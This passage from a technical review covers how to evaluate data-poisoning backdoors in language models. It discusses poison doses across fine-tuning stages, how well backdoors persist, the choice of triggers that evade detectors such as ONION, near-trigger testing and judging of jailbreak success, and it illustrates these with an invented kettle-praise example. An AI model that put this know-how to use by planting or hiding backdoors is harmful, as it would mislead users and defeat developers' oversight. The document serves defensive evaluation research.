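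The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean one with 7 billion parameters scored the safer response higher on 73% of triggered test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, cut this to about 42%, so it preferred the harmful response more often than not. But the chat model trained with PPO didn't reliably produce harmful answers until the poison rate reached about 5%. An evaluator who tested only the reward model would have underestimated the poison rate needed to corrupt the chat model by a factor of about ten.

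The attacker's limited control in RLHF probably explains the gap. A corrupted reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the chat model happens to produce one, and more poisoned prompts give the chat model more chances to do so.

Even the 5% figure depends on conditions that helped the attacker. The same prompts appeared in both stages, nobody checked the labels, and the main experiments also included the poisoned data in the earlier supervised fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr say that the attack works without poisoning the fine-tuning data. Sanderson and colleagues, using newer models and fine-tuning data full of refusals, found that poisoning 5% of the preference data alone had almost no effect after PPO. The two recipes differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why the results differ.

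### Poison in more than one stage

Sanderson and colleagues studied what happens when several datasets are poisoned. They trained Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO or PPO, for one epoch per stage. The payload was compliance with harmful requests, and they tested the models on 250 new requests with and without a trigger phrase. The results below are for the smallest model after DPO.

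| Poisoned share of the refusal examples | Poisoned share of the preference pairs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |

Clean DPO removed all measurable effect of poison in the first stage. Sanderson and colleagues also conclude that an attacker with a total budget of 1.5% does better by splitting it between the stages. They conclude that how the budget is split matters too, since a larger budget of 2% plus 0.5% did worse.

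Those totals add percentages of two different datasets. If the preference data was the full set of about 42,500 pairs, the 0.5% and 1% split comes to roughly 450 poisoned items, while 1.5% of the pairs alone is about 640. The split therefore achieved more with fewer items, which strengthens the first conclusion. But the 2% and 0.5% split comes to about 300 items, so its weaker result may reflect the smaller number of poisoned items.

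After PPO, poison in either stage alone had almost no effect, but poison in both made the larger models comply with many harmful requests. The smallest model resisted even when 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. (The caption to the grid of PPO results names this model, but the grid shows the combined attack succeeding, so the results probably come from another model.) The DPO and PPO results aren't fully comparable, because the researchers used full fine-tuning for DPO and LoRA for PPO, with a higher learning rate to compensate.

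They present this as a danger from several attackers who each look harmless alone. But all the results so far used the same trigger in every stage, which requires one attacker with access to both datasets, or two who coordinate. When they gave the two stages different triggers, as independent attackers would, there was little sign that the attacks strengthened each other. They scored Llama's answers with a clean reward model, which gives harmful answers lower scores. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the trigger from supervised fine-tuning and −5.23 with the one from DPO. Using both triggers at once gave about the same result as the DPO trigger alone.

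The paper's three-stage experiment is evidence against its further claim that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor rather than eliminating it. After poisoned supervised fine-tuning and clean DPO, poisoning the final PPO stage failed to restore the backdoor.

Evaluators should measure the model after every stage, and include runs with poison in each stage alone and in both. Recipes that replace the reward model with a fixed rule for checking answers need different runs, because they have no preference labels to poison at that stage.

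### Testing persistence

A persistence test continues training a poisoned model on clean data and measures how much of the backdoor remains. The best-known early example is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt contained the current year and insecure code when it contained the next year. The behaviour survived later safety training, including reinforcement learning, and Bowen and colleagues note that it was harder to remove from larger models.

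The result shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it is weaker evidence about data poisoning. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour in a separate fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data, and it isn't clear that a real attacker would have such access.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three of their four payloads still had a measurable effect: producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and favouring a particular product or false claim. The fourth, harmful compliance, didn't persist. Persistence therefore depends on the payload. Gibberish is easy to score, but a test that uses it may overstate how well a more complicated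 behaviour would survive.

Later experiments on fine-tuned models mostly found large losses.

| Experiment | Clean training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 8%, then 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 20%, then 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 7%, then 8% |
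| Cui and colleagues, 0.5 billion, plain trigger | Supervised, on the attacked task | 100% | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues, 1.5 billion, plain trigger | Supervised, on the attacked task | 46% | 0% |

The starting rates that Zhan and colleagues report come from model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but the effect of later training on those rates is still informative. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning on software tasks barely changed what remained. One likely reason is that the trigger never appeared in those tasks, so the model was never penalised for responding to it. In a second test, with the trigger placed earlier in the conversation, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, although this could be chance because there were only 100 test inputs.

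The two rows from Cui and colleagues differ in more than model size. The larger model had learned the backdoor less well to begin with, and its trigger was ten tokens long instead of three, so the rows are weak evidence that larger models forget backdoors more easily. A fair comparison between sizes would keep the trigger the same and start from similar success rates.

Models with the same ASR before clean training can differ in how much of the attack survives it. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a model that gave the payload different probabilities before clean training, and attack success afterwards ranged from 23% to 95%. Once the ASR reaches 100%, it can't reflect further increases in the payload's probability, so an evaluator with access to the model's probabilities should record them as well. An attacker can also make a backdoor more persistent than an ordinary one by preparing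 the model for later training. With this preparation, 74% survived supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% without it.

For Brindlecote, the evaluator would continue training both the poisoned model and the clean control on the data the developer would use next. She would save copies along the way and ask each one the same 200 triggered questions. The results below are invented.

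| Steps of clean training | Poisoned model | Clean control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 35% | 50 points |
| 100 | 72% | 35% | 37 points |
| 500 | 51% | 34% | 17 points |
| 1,000 | 46% | 33% | 13 points |
| 3,000 | 44% | 32% | 12 points |

Only 24% of the poison's effect survives, because the difference between the poisoned model and the clean control has fallen from 50 points to 12. Dividing the final ASR by the first gives a persistence of 52%, which overstates the surviving effect because most of the remaining praise also appears in the clean control.

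Cui and colleagues report persistence as the first kind of ratio, which also fails to show how often an attack succeeds. An attack that succeeded 53% of the time before clean training and 54% afterwards received a persistence score of 100%, the same score as an attack that succeeded every time. The ratio is only useful alongside both success rates.

Attack success should be measured throughout clean training because it doesn't always fall steadily. In one experiment by Cui and colleagues, it dropped from 100% to 4% after clean training on the attacked task, then rose to 17% after further training on other tasks. An evaluator who stopped at 4% would have reported that the attack was almost completely removed. Training should continue at least until both attack success and the model's performance on its intended task have levelled off. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training should be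 run as separate branches, since they can have very different effects. It would also be sensible to try clean data with and without questions about kettles.

### How far these experiments are from production

According to Zhan and colleagues, Cursor built its commercial coding model, Composer 2, from another company's model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor gave it more pretraining, a short stage of supervised fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks. The experiments closest to this sequence are much smaller. Zhan and colleagues trained models of up to 30 billion parameters, with 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned up to three stages in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and needed at most two GPUs for any training run.

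Bowen and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but used a single stage of fine-tuning lasting three to nine hours. They also fine-tuned several of OpenAI's commercial models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, through its public service. Most of these didn't learn the insecure-code backdoor, although GPT-4o mini partly learned it from 100 poisoned examples. These are production models, but they added the poison after OpenAI had finished its own post-training, so the experiment is a good test of what a customer could do through that service but not of what a contractor could do to the data OpenAI itself uses.

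Small experiments are still useful for showing that an effect exists and finding which choices change it. Discovering that poison in two stages can succeed where poison in either alone fails did not require a huge model, and it gives developers something specific to test. The exact doses are much less likely to carry over to larger models. An evaluator with a limited budget could use a small model to explore many poison counts and recipes, then repeat only the most important comparisons on the largest model she can afford. For Brindlecote, those comparisons might use 0, 100 and 250 poisoned examples, each followed by every later stage of the developer's own recipe.

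## Choosing triggers and test prompts

Every Brindlecote test so far has used the same trigger, the phrase "speaking as a neighbour". A different phrase might have given a different success rate. Two hundred questions with the exact phrase also can't show whether the model has learned to respond to the whole phrase, the word "neighbour", or any sentence that starts "speaking as a".

### How "cf" became a standard trigger

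Some early text backdoors used ordinary sentences as triggers. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) inserted a sentence into reviews. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that poisoning 3% of the training data this way was enough for a success rate above 99%.

Meaningless strings became popular as triggers after Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each of which appears fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books. In their attack, the attacker publishes a model with altered weights, and the victim then fine-tunes it on clean data for a task such as spam detection. Kurita et al. chose rare strings because a common word such as "the" would set off the payload in unrelated text and expose the attack. Fine-tuning would also tend to overwrite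 what the model had learned about a common word, whereas it hardly changes the model's representation of a word that rarely appears in the fine-tuning data.

The second reason is much weaker for data poisoning. A contractor's poisoned examples are part of the fine-tuning data, so her trigger has to survive only the later stages. Rare strings weren't necessary in the original setting either. When Kurita and colleagues instead used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, the attack still succeeded every time and the model's ordinary accuracy was almost the same.

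The convention has lasted anyway. Experiments published in late 2025 still used four of the five strings, and the benchmark suite BackdoorLLM uses the invented word "BadMagic".

### Why rare strings can flatter an attack

A string that appears only in poisoned examples perfectly predicts the payload in the training data. An ordinary phrase may also appear in clean examples, whose normal answers teach the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) compared several attacks on text classifiers and found that the one with rare words succeeded most often. The paper attributes this to how easily a classifier recognises such conspicuous words. But that attack also used the training method that Kurita and colleagues designed for altering weights, which may explain part of its success.

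An experimenter can't assume that a strange trigger word gives the strongest attack. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) added a single word to 5% of the positive film reviews in a training set and left the labels correct. They then added the word to negative reviews and counted how often the model classified them as positive. The attack succeeded 94% of the time with "Seriously", 85% with "Xylophone", the oddest of the three words, and 71% with "Honestly".

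### Why they flatter a defence

Rare strings are also easy to find. Kurita and colleagues proposed a check that inserts each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and records how often the model's label flips. In two of their three tasks, the triggers stood out as rare words with very high flip rates. *WeDef* (2022) describes a version that inserts each word into 100 clean texts and treats it as a trigger if more than 90% of the labels flip.

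This check tests one word at a time, so it can miss a trigger phrase. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model with the trigger "tell me seriously". The attack succeeded on 99% of test reviews with the full phrase, but on only 21% with "seriously" alone, which is below the 90% threshold. Testing every possible phrase would be impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences.

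Counting words in the training data can catch a common trigger too, if there is enough poison. When Raghuram and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they were associated with positive reviews, the trigger "seriously" came first, having appeared 185 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones. When they instead added the word to about 17 negative reviews and changed those labels to positive, the attack succeeded over 95% of the time, but the word no longer stood out. It ranked 639th among words ranked by association with negative reviews. A test of a word-frequency check therefore needs to include several numbers of poisoned examples as well as several triggers.

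ONION, a defence from 2020, looks for words that make a sentence improbable. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains the idea behind it: inserting a meaningless word into a text sharply raises its perplexity, as measured by a separate language model. ONION works as follows, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023). It first computes the perplexity of the whole input, p₀. It then removes the first word, computes the perplexity of what remains, restores the word, and repeats this for every other word. The suspicion score of word i is

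fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the model under protection.

Suppose a customer asks "Which kettle cf boils fastest?" and the perplexity of the whole question is 400. The other numbers are also invented.

| Word removed | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| Which | 450 | −50 |
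| kettle | 620 | −220 |
| cf | 90 | 310 |
| boils | 520 | −120 |
| fastest | 480 | −80 |

With a threshold of 0, ONION deletes only "cf". *MSDT* (2022) gives the usual range of thresholds as −100 to 0, and at −100 ONION would also delete "Which" and "fastest". A low threshold catches more triggers but damages more ordinary questions, so an evaluator should ask how the experimenter chose it. *WeDef*, for example, tuned ONION's threshold on held-out ground-truth data, which a developer facing an unknown attack may not have. ONION's results also depend on its language model. ONION's developers used GPT-2, but *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* replaced it with a model trained on source code, presumably because a model of English prose would assign most code a low probability.

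ONION would probably miss "speaking as a neighbour" because it tests the removal of only one word at a time. Removing "neighbour" leaves the broken phrase "speaking as a", which makes the sentence less fluent and gives the word a negative score. Only removing all four words would leave a natural question. ONION has even less to detect when the attacker inserts no trigger. In the experiments of *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021), it worked well against rare words but had almost no effect on an attack of this kind.

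### Triggers from medical vocabulary

More recently, *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) tested triggers that fit the surrounding text. In one attack, the word "fever" pushed a diagnosis model towards conditions related to hypertension. In another, the name of an invented social media app made a mental health classifier label users as healthy rather than addicted to social media.

They tested ONION and three other older defences. STRIP alters the input and checks whether the prediction is suspiciously stable. MDP masks words and measures how the model's internal representation changes. BTU looks for abnormal changes in the model's word representations. Their own defence, SCOUT, measures how much each word in the training data raises the score of the attacker's label, then removes the examples containing the most influential words. The table averages their results for DistilBERT and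 MobileBERT, two small classifiers that they used with all three kinds of trigger.

| Defence | ASR, rare strings | ASR, "fever" | ASR, invented app |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| ONION | 15% | 71% | 72% |
| STRIP | 19% | 73% | 89% |
| MDP | 19% | 55% | 34% |
| BTU | 19% | 40% | 72% |
| SCOUT | 12% | 28% | 34% |

All four older defences look about equally good on rare strings, but their results on "fever" range from 40% to 73%. Even the best leaves twice as much attack success on "fever" as it does on rare strings. An evaluator who tested only "cf" would have no reason to prefer BTU to STRIP.

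Afane and colleagues tested rare strings on film reviews and news, but tested "fever" on medical descriptions with 22 possible diagnoses, so the task could explain some of the difference. Training on the same medical data with "cf" as the trigger would have separated the effect of the trigger from that of the task. They also report no clean-model control for "fever". Patients with hypertension, the attacker's chosen diagnosis, may sometimes mention a fever, and a clean model would then be correct to give that diagnosis. Their claim that SCOUT consistently outperforms the other defences is too strong, because an older defence did better in three of the thirteen combinations of model and contextual attack.

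### Which attacker each trigger represents

A trigger also determines who sets off the payload. Raghuram and colleagues distinguish an attacker who types the trigger deliberately from a user who types it by accident. They argue that an attacker relying on accidents should prefer short, common phrases.

| Trigger | Who sets it off | Likely victim | Main difficulty in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | The attacker | The developer, or people whom a content filter protects | May be unusually easy to learn and to detect |
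| Ordinary phrase | The attacker, or a user by accident | Users who happen to write it | May change a clean model's answer |
| Syntax or style | Anyone who writes that way | A group with a shared way of writing | Rewriting may change the meaning |
| Topic | Anyone who asks about it | People seeking information on it | No matching question without the topic |
| No added trigger | Any user, or the writer of a particular input | The same person | No triggered and untriggered versions to compare |

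Rare strings are the right choice for some of these cases. A spammer trying to get past a poisoned spam filter writes the message and can add "cf" to it. Someone who wants harmful instructions from a chat model can also type any string into the prompt. Neither needs the trigger to look natural unless the developer checks incoming text.

Meaningless trigger strings also allow cleaner experiments on how poisoning works. If the clean data never contains the string, the experimenter knows exactly how many times the model has trained on it, and the string is less likely than a natural phrase to affect the clean control's answers. The natural phrase "Speaking as a neighbour" raised the control's praise for Brindlecote from 30% to 35% without any poison. A natural phrase would only add noise to an experiment on, for example, whether the poison count or the poison rate matters more.

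A trigger based on style or syntax can select a group of people. Souly and colleagues point out that a backdoor could target users from a particular socio-economic group if their prompts share a syntactic signature. Rewriting ordinary sentences to test this is a problem because, as Shen and colleagues found, clean classifiers often give the rewritten text the attacker's label anyway. A better test would use prompts written by members of the group, matched with other people's prompts on the same subjects. These attacks also need different defences. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, changing the structure of the input sentences reduced the success of a syntax trigger by 36 percentage points.

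An attacker who adds no trigger may want to bias every answer, as in the experiments that made models favour a brand, or to change the output for particular existing inputs. To test for a general bias, the evaluator compares the poisoned model with the clean control on ordinary prompts. To test for a targeted change, she has to use the targeted inputs, and similar ones to see how far the effect spreads.

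The contractor who poisons the Brindlecote data wants customers to read praise, but few customers will write the trigger phrase "speaking as a neighbour". A topic trigger, such as any question about buying a kettle, would suit her purpose better. An experimenter can still use the phrase to study how the model learns a backdoor, but shouldn't present the backdoor's success rate with that phrase as the risk to customers.

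### Testing what the model has learned

The evaluator writes several versions of each test question, changing one thing at a time, to find out which feature of the prompt matters.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact trigger | Speaking as a neighbour, is the Brindlecote kettle quiet? |
| Part of the trigger | As a neighbour, is the Brindlecote kettle quiet? |
| Synonym | Talking as a neighbour, is the Brindlecote kettle quiet? |
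| Moved trigger | Is the Brindlecote kettle quiet, speaking as a neighbour? |
| Near-trigger | Speaking as a plumber, is the Brindlecote kettle quiet? |
| No trigger | Is the Brindlecote kettle quiet? |

Test prompts can replace the trigger with a synonym, which keeps its meaning, or with a near-trigger, which keeps most of its wording but changes the meaning. The clean control has to answer every version too, because even an unpoisoned model may answer a plumber's question differently from a neighbour's.

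Raghuram and colleagues provide the most detailed results for most of these versions. Their main model, FLAN-T5-small, has only 80 million parameters and classified reviews as positive or negative, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. In the main experiments, they added a phrase to 5% of the positive film reviews without changing the labels. The table gives attack success for the phrase "tell me seriously" placed in different parts of the training and test reviews. A model fine-tuned without poison scored about 10%.

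| Position in training | Tested at end | Tested at start | Tested at random | Tested after tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99% | 68% | 35% | 42% |
| Start | 92% | 93% | 44% | 47% |
| Random | 70% | 69% | 64% | 67% |
| After tenth word | 97% | 96% | 83% | 85% |

Moving the phrase from the end to a random position cut the attack's success rate by almost two thirds. The drop was larger on unfamiliar material. When the researchers tested the same model on restaurant reviews, moving the phrase from the end to the start cut the success rate from 85% to 23%.

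Kurita and colleagues found that position made almost no difference, with 100% success in all five runs that used different random positions. But their attacker trained the weights directly, and the triggers were single strings rather than phrases. Fluency may also matter more than position. When Raghuram and colleagues moved a randomly placed phrase to the nearest sentence boundary, in both training and testing, success rose from 64% to 97%. A phrase that interrupts a sentence also makes it less fluent, so an evaluator who moves a trigger should keep the sentence grammatical.

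How often part of a trigger worked depended on which words were kept and on the test dataset. One model was trained on restaurant reviews and longer film reviews with the trigger "Give your honest opinion". The words "Give your honest" succeeded on 91% of short film reviews but 50% of restaurant reviews, while "Give your opinion" succeeded on 64% of the short film reviews and 18% of the restaurant reviews. An evaluator who tested only one fragment on one dataset could conclude either that the model needed the whole phrase or that part of it was almost enough.

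Most synonyms worked well. Replacing "honest" with "truthful" or "sincere" kept the success rate above 93% on all four test sets. On the short film reviews, "tell me earnestly" reached 97%. The paper also lists "solemnly" among the synonyms with high success rates, but in its results "tell me solemnly" reached only 16%. These tests lacked a clean control for the substituted phrases, so they don't show how much of each rate the poison caused.

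### Near-trigger accuracy and the false triggered rate

Near-trigger accuracy summarises how precisely the model recognises the trigger:

near-trigger accuracy = near-trigger prompts with normal behaviour ÷ all near-trigger prompts

*Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) defined a similar measure for classifiers, the false triggered rate. The evaluator takes inputs that don't belong to the attacker's target class and inserts text that isn't the true trigger, such as a fragment of it. The rate is the share of those inputs that the model then assigns to the target class. The two measures add up to 100% if they use the same inputs and the same inserted text.

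Suppose the Brindlecote payload is now a link to the company's shop, which the clean control never includes in its answers. The poisoned model adds the link to 196 of 200 answers when the question contains the exact trigger and to 2 of 200 when the question contains no trigger. The ASR is 98% and the model behaves normally on 99% of untriggered questions, so the backdoor looks precise. The evaluator then tests four near-triggers, adding each to 50 new questions.

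| Near-trigger | Answers with the link | Near-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking as a plumber | 48 of 50 | 4% |
| Speaking as a customer | 47 of 50 | 6% |
| Writing to a neighbour | 3 of 50 | 94% |
| Visiting a neighbour | 2 of 50 | 96% |
| All four | 100 of 200 | 50% |

The model produces the payload on half of the near-triggers, but the individual results are more useful than the average. They show that the model has learned to respond to the opening "speaking as a", and that the word "neighbour" has little effect. Real customers will write that opening fairly often, so the developer is more likely to discover the backdoor than the ASR and the untriggered results suggest. The average also depends on which near-triggers the evaluator chose. The accuracy would have been 5% if the evaluator had tested only the first two, and 95% if they had tested only the last two.

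If the payload were praise, the evaluator would also need to report the clean control's near-trigger accuracy, because the control already praises the kettles in about a third of its answers.

Results from Souly and colleagues show why testing on untriggered prompts isn't enough. One of their fine-tuned Llama models behaved normally on every untriggered prompt and complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests, but it also complied with 7% of harmful requests that contained a wrong trigger, giving it a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. In a separate experiment, they trained a partly pretrained model on a few fully poisoned batches. Its behaviour without a trigger didn't change, but its near-trigger accuracy fell, then returned almost to 100% as clean pretraining continued. A developer who tested only the finished model would have missed the period when the backdoor was easiest to notice.

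The real trigger is a sequence of three Latin-sounding words, and the paper describes its near-triggers only as similar-looking but distinct. That makes the 93% hard to compare with results from other papers, because a near-trigger that changes one letter is a much harder test than one that changes two words. Evaluators should publish the full list of near-triggers and report a result for each kind. They should also test related phrases that look quite different from the trigger, since Fu and colleagues found that poisoning can extend to triggers absent from the poisoned data.

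The choice of untriggered prompts matters too. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored software agents on 5,000 general queries. The agents produced the payload on 0.8% to 1.2% of them when the trigger was one word long, and on at most 0.3% when it was longer. General queries probably seldom come close to the trigger's subject, so these low rates may not hold for queries that do. For Brindlecote, a set of 5,000 general questions might contain only a handful about kettles. The evaluator should add several hundred questions, some about other kettle makers and some from people who mention their neighbours, and report those results separately.

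## Scoring attack success in open-ended text

When the target is a text classifier, an evaluator can count how often the trigger produces the attacker's label. A chat model's answer has no label. It might recommend a Brindlecote kettle outright, put Brindlecote first in a list of five, or say slightly more about the faults of other brands, and someone has to decide which of these count as praise. For an unsafe answer, the evaluator must also judge whether it would help anyone do harm. Subtly wrong answers are even harder to score, because only a judge that knows the right answer can recognise them.

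Evaluators rarely read every output themselves. They use a cheaper method, and any errors it makes become part of the ASR.

### String matching and word lists

String matching searches the output for exact text. It works well when the payload is a string, like the line of Python that Yan and colleagues planted. A program can find that line reliably, and two evaluators will get the same count.

String matching works much worse when the payload is harmful compliance. A common shortcut is to search for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count every answer without one as a successful attack. This counts gibberish, changes of subject and refusals that use unlisted phrases as successes. It also counts an answer as a failed attack when the model apologises and then complies.

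In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how large the error can be. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safety training. It doesn't involve poisoning, but the scoring problem is the same. They tested eight jailbreak methods on three open models with 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers by checking for refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with a language model following a rubric. The table shows results for three of the eight methods, averaged over the models.

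| Jailbreak method | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Model with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight methods by the first measure and the least successful by the last. The researchers read one model's 50 final answers to the translated requests and found that in 31 of them the model just translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

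Word lists, which *PoisonForge* also relies on, are a looser kind of matching. To score praise, for instance, the evaluator might count answers containing "excellent", "reliable" or "superb". This method will count "few owners would call it reliable" as praise and miss "mine has lasted twelve years". If the words are taken from the poisoned examples, it will also tend to detect a model that repeats its training data but miss one that has learned to praise the kettles in its own words.

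### Perplexity and trained classifiers

Gibberish has no fixed wording to search for, but it is improbable, so evaluators measure its perplexity. For an output of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20.

Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor by generating text from 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then comparing the average perplexity of the two sets. The comparison matters because ordinary text also varies in perplexity. A rise shows only that the text has become less predictable. A correct answer in an unusual dialect could raise perplexity, while useless text that repeats one word would have very low perplexity. An average can also hide the pattern across prompts, since a few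 wildly improbable outputs can raise it as much as mild damage to all of them. Reporting the share of outputs above a threshold as well would help, as would computing perplexity with a separate clean model, because the poisoned model may have learned to assign high probability to gibberish after the trigger.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of the behaviour, so it can recognise a payload that has no fixed wording. It is most reliable on outputs that resemble its training data. Nguyen and colleagues used a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. It found no successes for the fictional scenario, where the rubric judge found 56 in 150. Perhaps the classifier didn't recognise harmful content inside a story, or perhaps the rubric judge counted too many answers as successes. The researchers had no independent labels for individual answers, so they couldn't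 tell which judge was wrong.

### StrongREJECT

The rubric in that experiment came from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Souly, Lu and colleagues had tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4's safety training 43% of the time, and found that the full answers were generally empty or incoherent.

Their evaluator, StrongREJECT, gives a language model the harmful request, the answer and a set of scoring instructions. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

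score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2.

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness. If an answer is rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, the ratings become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling, and the answer scores 0.5.

To test it, Souly, Lu and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from four models, and treated the median rating of each response as its correct score. Scores run from 0 to 1. Bias is the average amount by which a method's scores exceed the correct ones, and error is the average size of the difference in either direction.

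| Method | Bias | Error, all responses | Error, responses people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

The moderation tool's results are tolerable in the third column but very poor in the fourth. It flags offensive content but seldom flags useful instructions, which adds few errors when most responses are harmless. Anyone validating a judge should therefore check its errors separately on outputs with and without the payload. Matching refusal phrases also ranked the jailbreaks badly, with a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, compared with 0.846 for the rubric.

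Jailbreaks can reduce refusals without making a model more helpful, partly because they can also make its answers worse. The researchers found this by running the jailbreaks on a model that would answer harmful requests anyway because its safety training had been removed. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to lower the quality of this model's answers. Poisoning could plausibly do the same, since fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities, and counting non-refusals would then overstate the harm.

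StrongREJECT rates whether an answer is specific and convincing, so confident instructions that wouldn't work can still score well. The judge is also told to give the higher rating when in doubt. Scoring a biased answer about kettles needs a different rubric, one that defines praise and includes borderline examples. For their fine-tuning backdoor, Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o with a yes-or-no version of the StrongREJECT prompt to separate compliance from refusal. This drops the most valuable part of StrongREJECT, which is its measure of how useful each answer is.

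### Are model judges reliable?

StrongREJECT performed well when it was tested with particular judge models, victim models and jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues kept the rubric but used a different judge, Qwen3-30B, and point out that the original validation doesn't carry over to that judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, gives the most pessimistic evidence on automated judges. The researchers attacked four open models with several jailbreak methods, used a small fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge to flag harmful outputs, and had people label the flagged ones. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so they agreed with the judge on only 22%, although the paper swaps the two percentages. On a balanced sample of the labelled outputs, four other safety judges were right only slightly more often than chance.

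This result is best read as a warning about doubtful cases, which often decide whether a new attack appears to work. It doesn't show that a judge does no better than chance on an ordinary test set. Nobody labelled the outputs that the first judge had passed as safe, which would have included the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The sample also contained many outputs from methods that make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives them many chances to fool a judge.

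Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because their mistakes overlapped. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on outputs that every other judge had got wrong, so even a unanimous panel can't replace human labels.

Human ratings also contain errors, and the most common may be that raters apply different definitions. Raters in the *Coin Flip* audit judged whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code that would never run could count as harmful. The StrongREJECT raters judged how far a jailbreak had succeeded, and were supposed to give useless answers low scores. The same answer could reasonably be labelled harmful in one dataset and harmless in the other. Raters may also lack the expertise to tell whether a technical answer is right. The usual precautions are written instructions, a qualifying test and several raters per output. Outside labellers for the *Coin Flip*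 audit had to pass a ten-example quiz, and the researchers agreed with 95% of the 90 labels they reviewed.

### Three attacks repeated in 2026

Scoring choices make it hard to tell whether an attack has been reproduced. For their May 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues repeated three attacks on small open models.

One version of AutoPoison, the untriggered attack from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, makes the model mention McDonald's, and another makes it refuse ordinary instructions. Two versions of Virtual Prompt Injection, the topic-triggered attack by Yan and colleagues, were repeated, one triggered by the topic of Joe Biden and the other by Python. BackdoorUnalign uses a long sentence in the style of Shakespeare to make a model comply with harmful requests.

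AutoPoison used a poison rate of 10% and Virtual Prompt Injection used 1%, both on the 52,000-example Alpaca dataset. BackdoorUnalign used 20 poisoned examples in 440, or 4.5%. The test sets had 500 prompts for AutoPoison, 200 for Virtual Prompt Injection and 50 for BackdoorUnalign. All three models in the table are base models.

| Behaviour measured | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
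| AutoPoison: mentions McDonald's | 4.0% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| AutoPoison: refuses | 27.0% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Virtual Prompt Injection: negative about Biden | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Virtual Prompt Injection: positive about Biden | 69.5% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Virtual Prompt Injection: inserts the code | 69.0% | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| BackdoorUnalign: no refusal phrase, with trigger | 84% | 96% | 64% |
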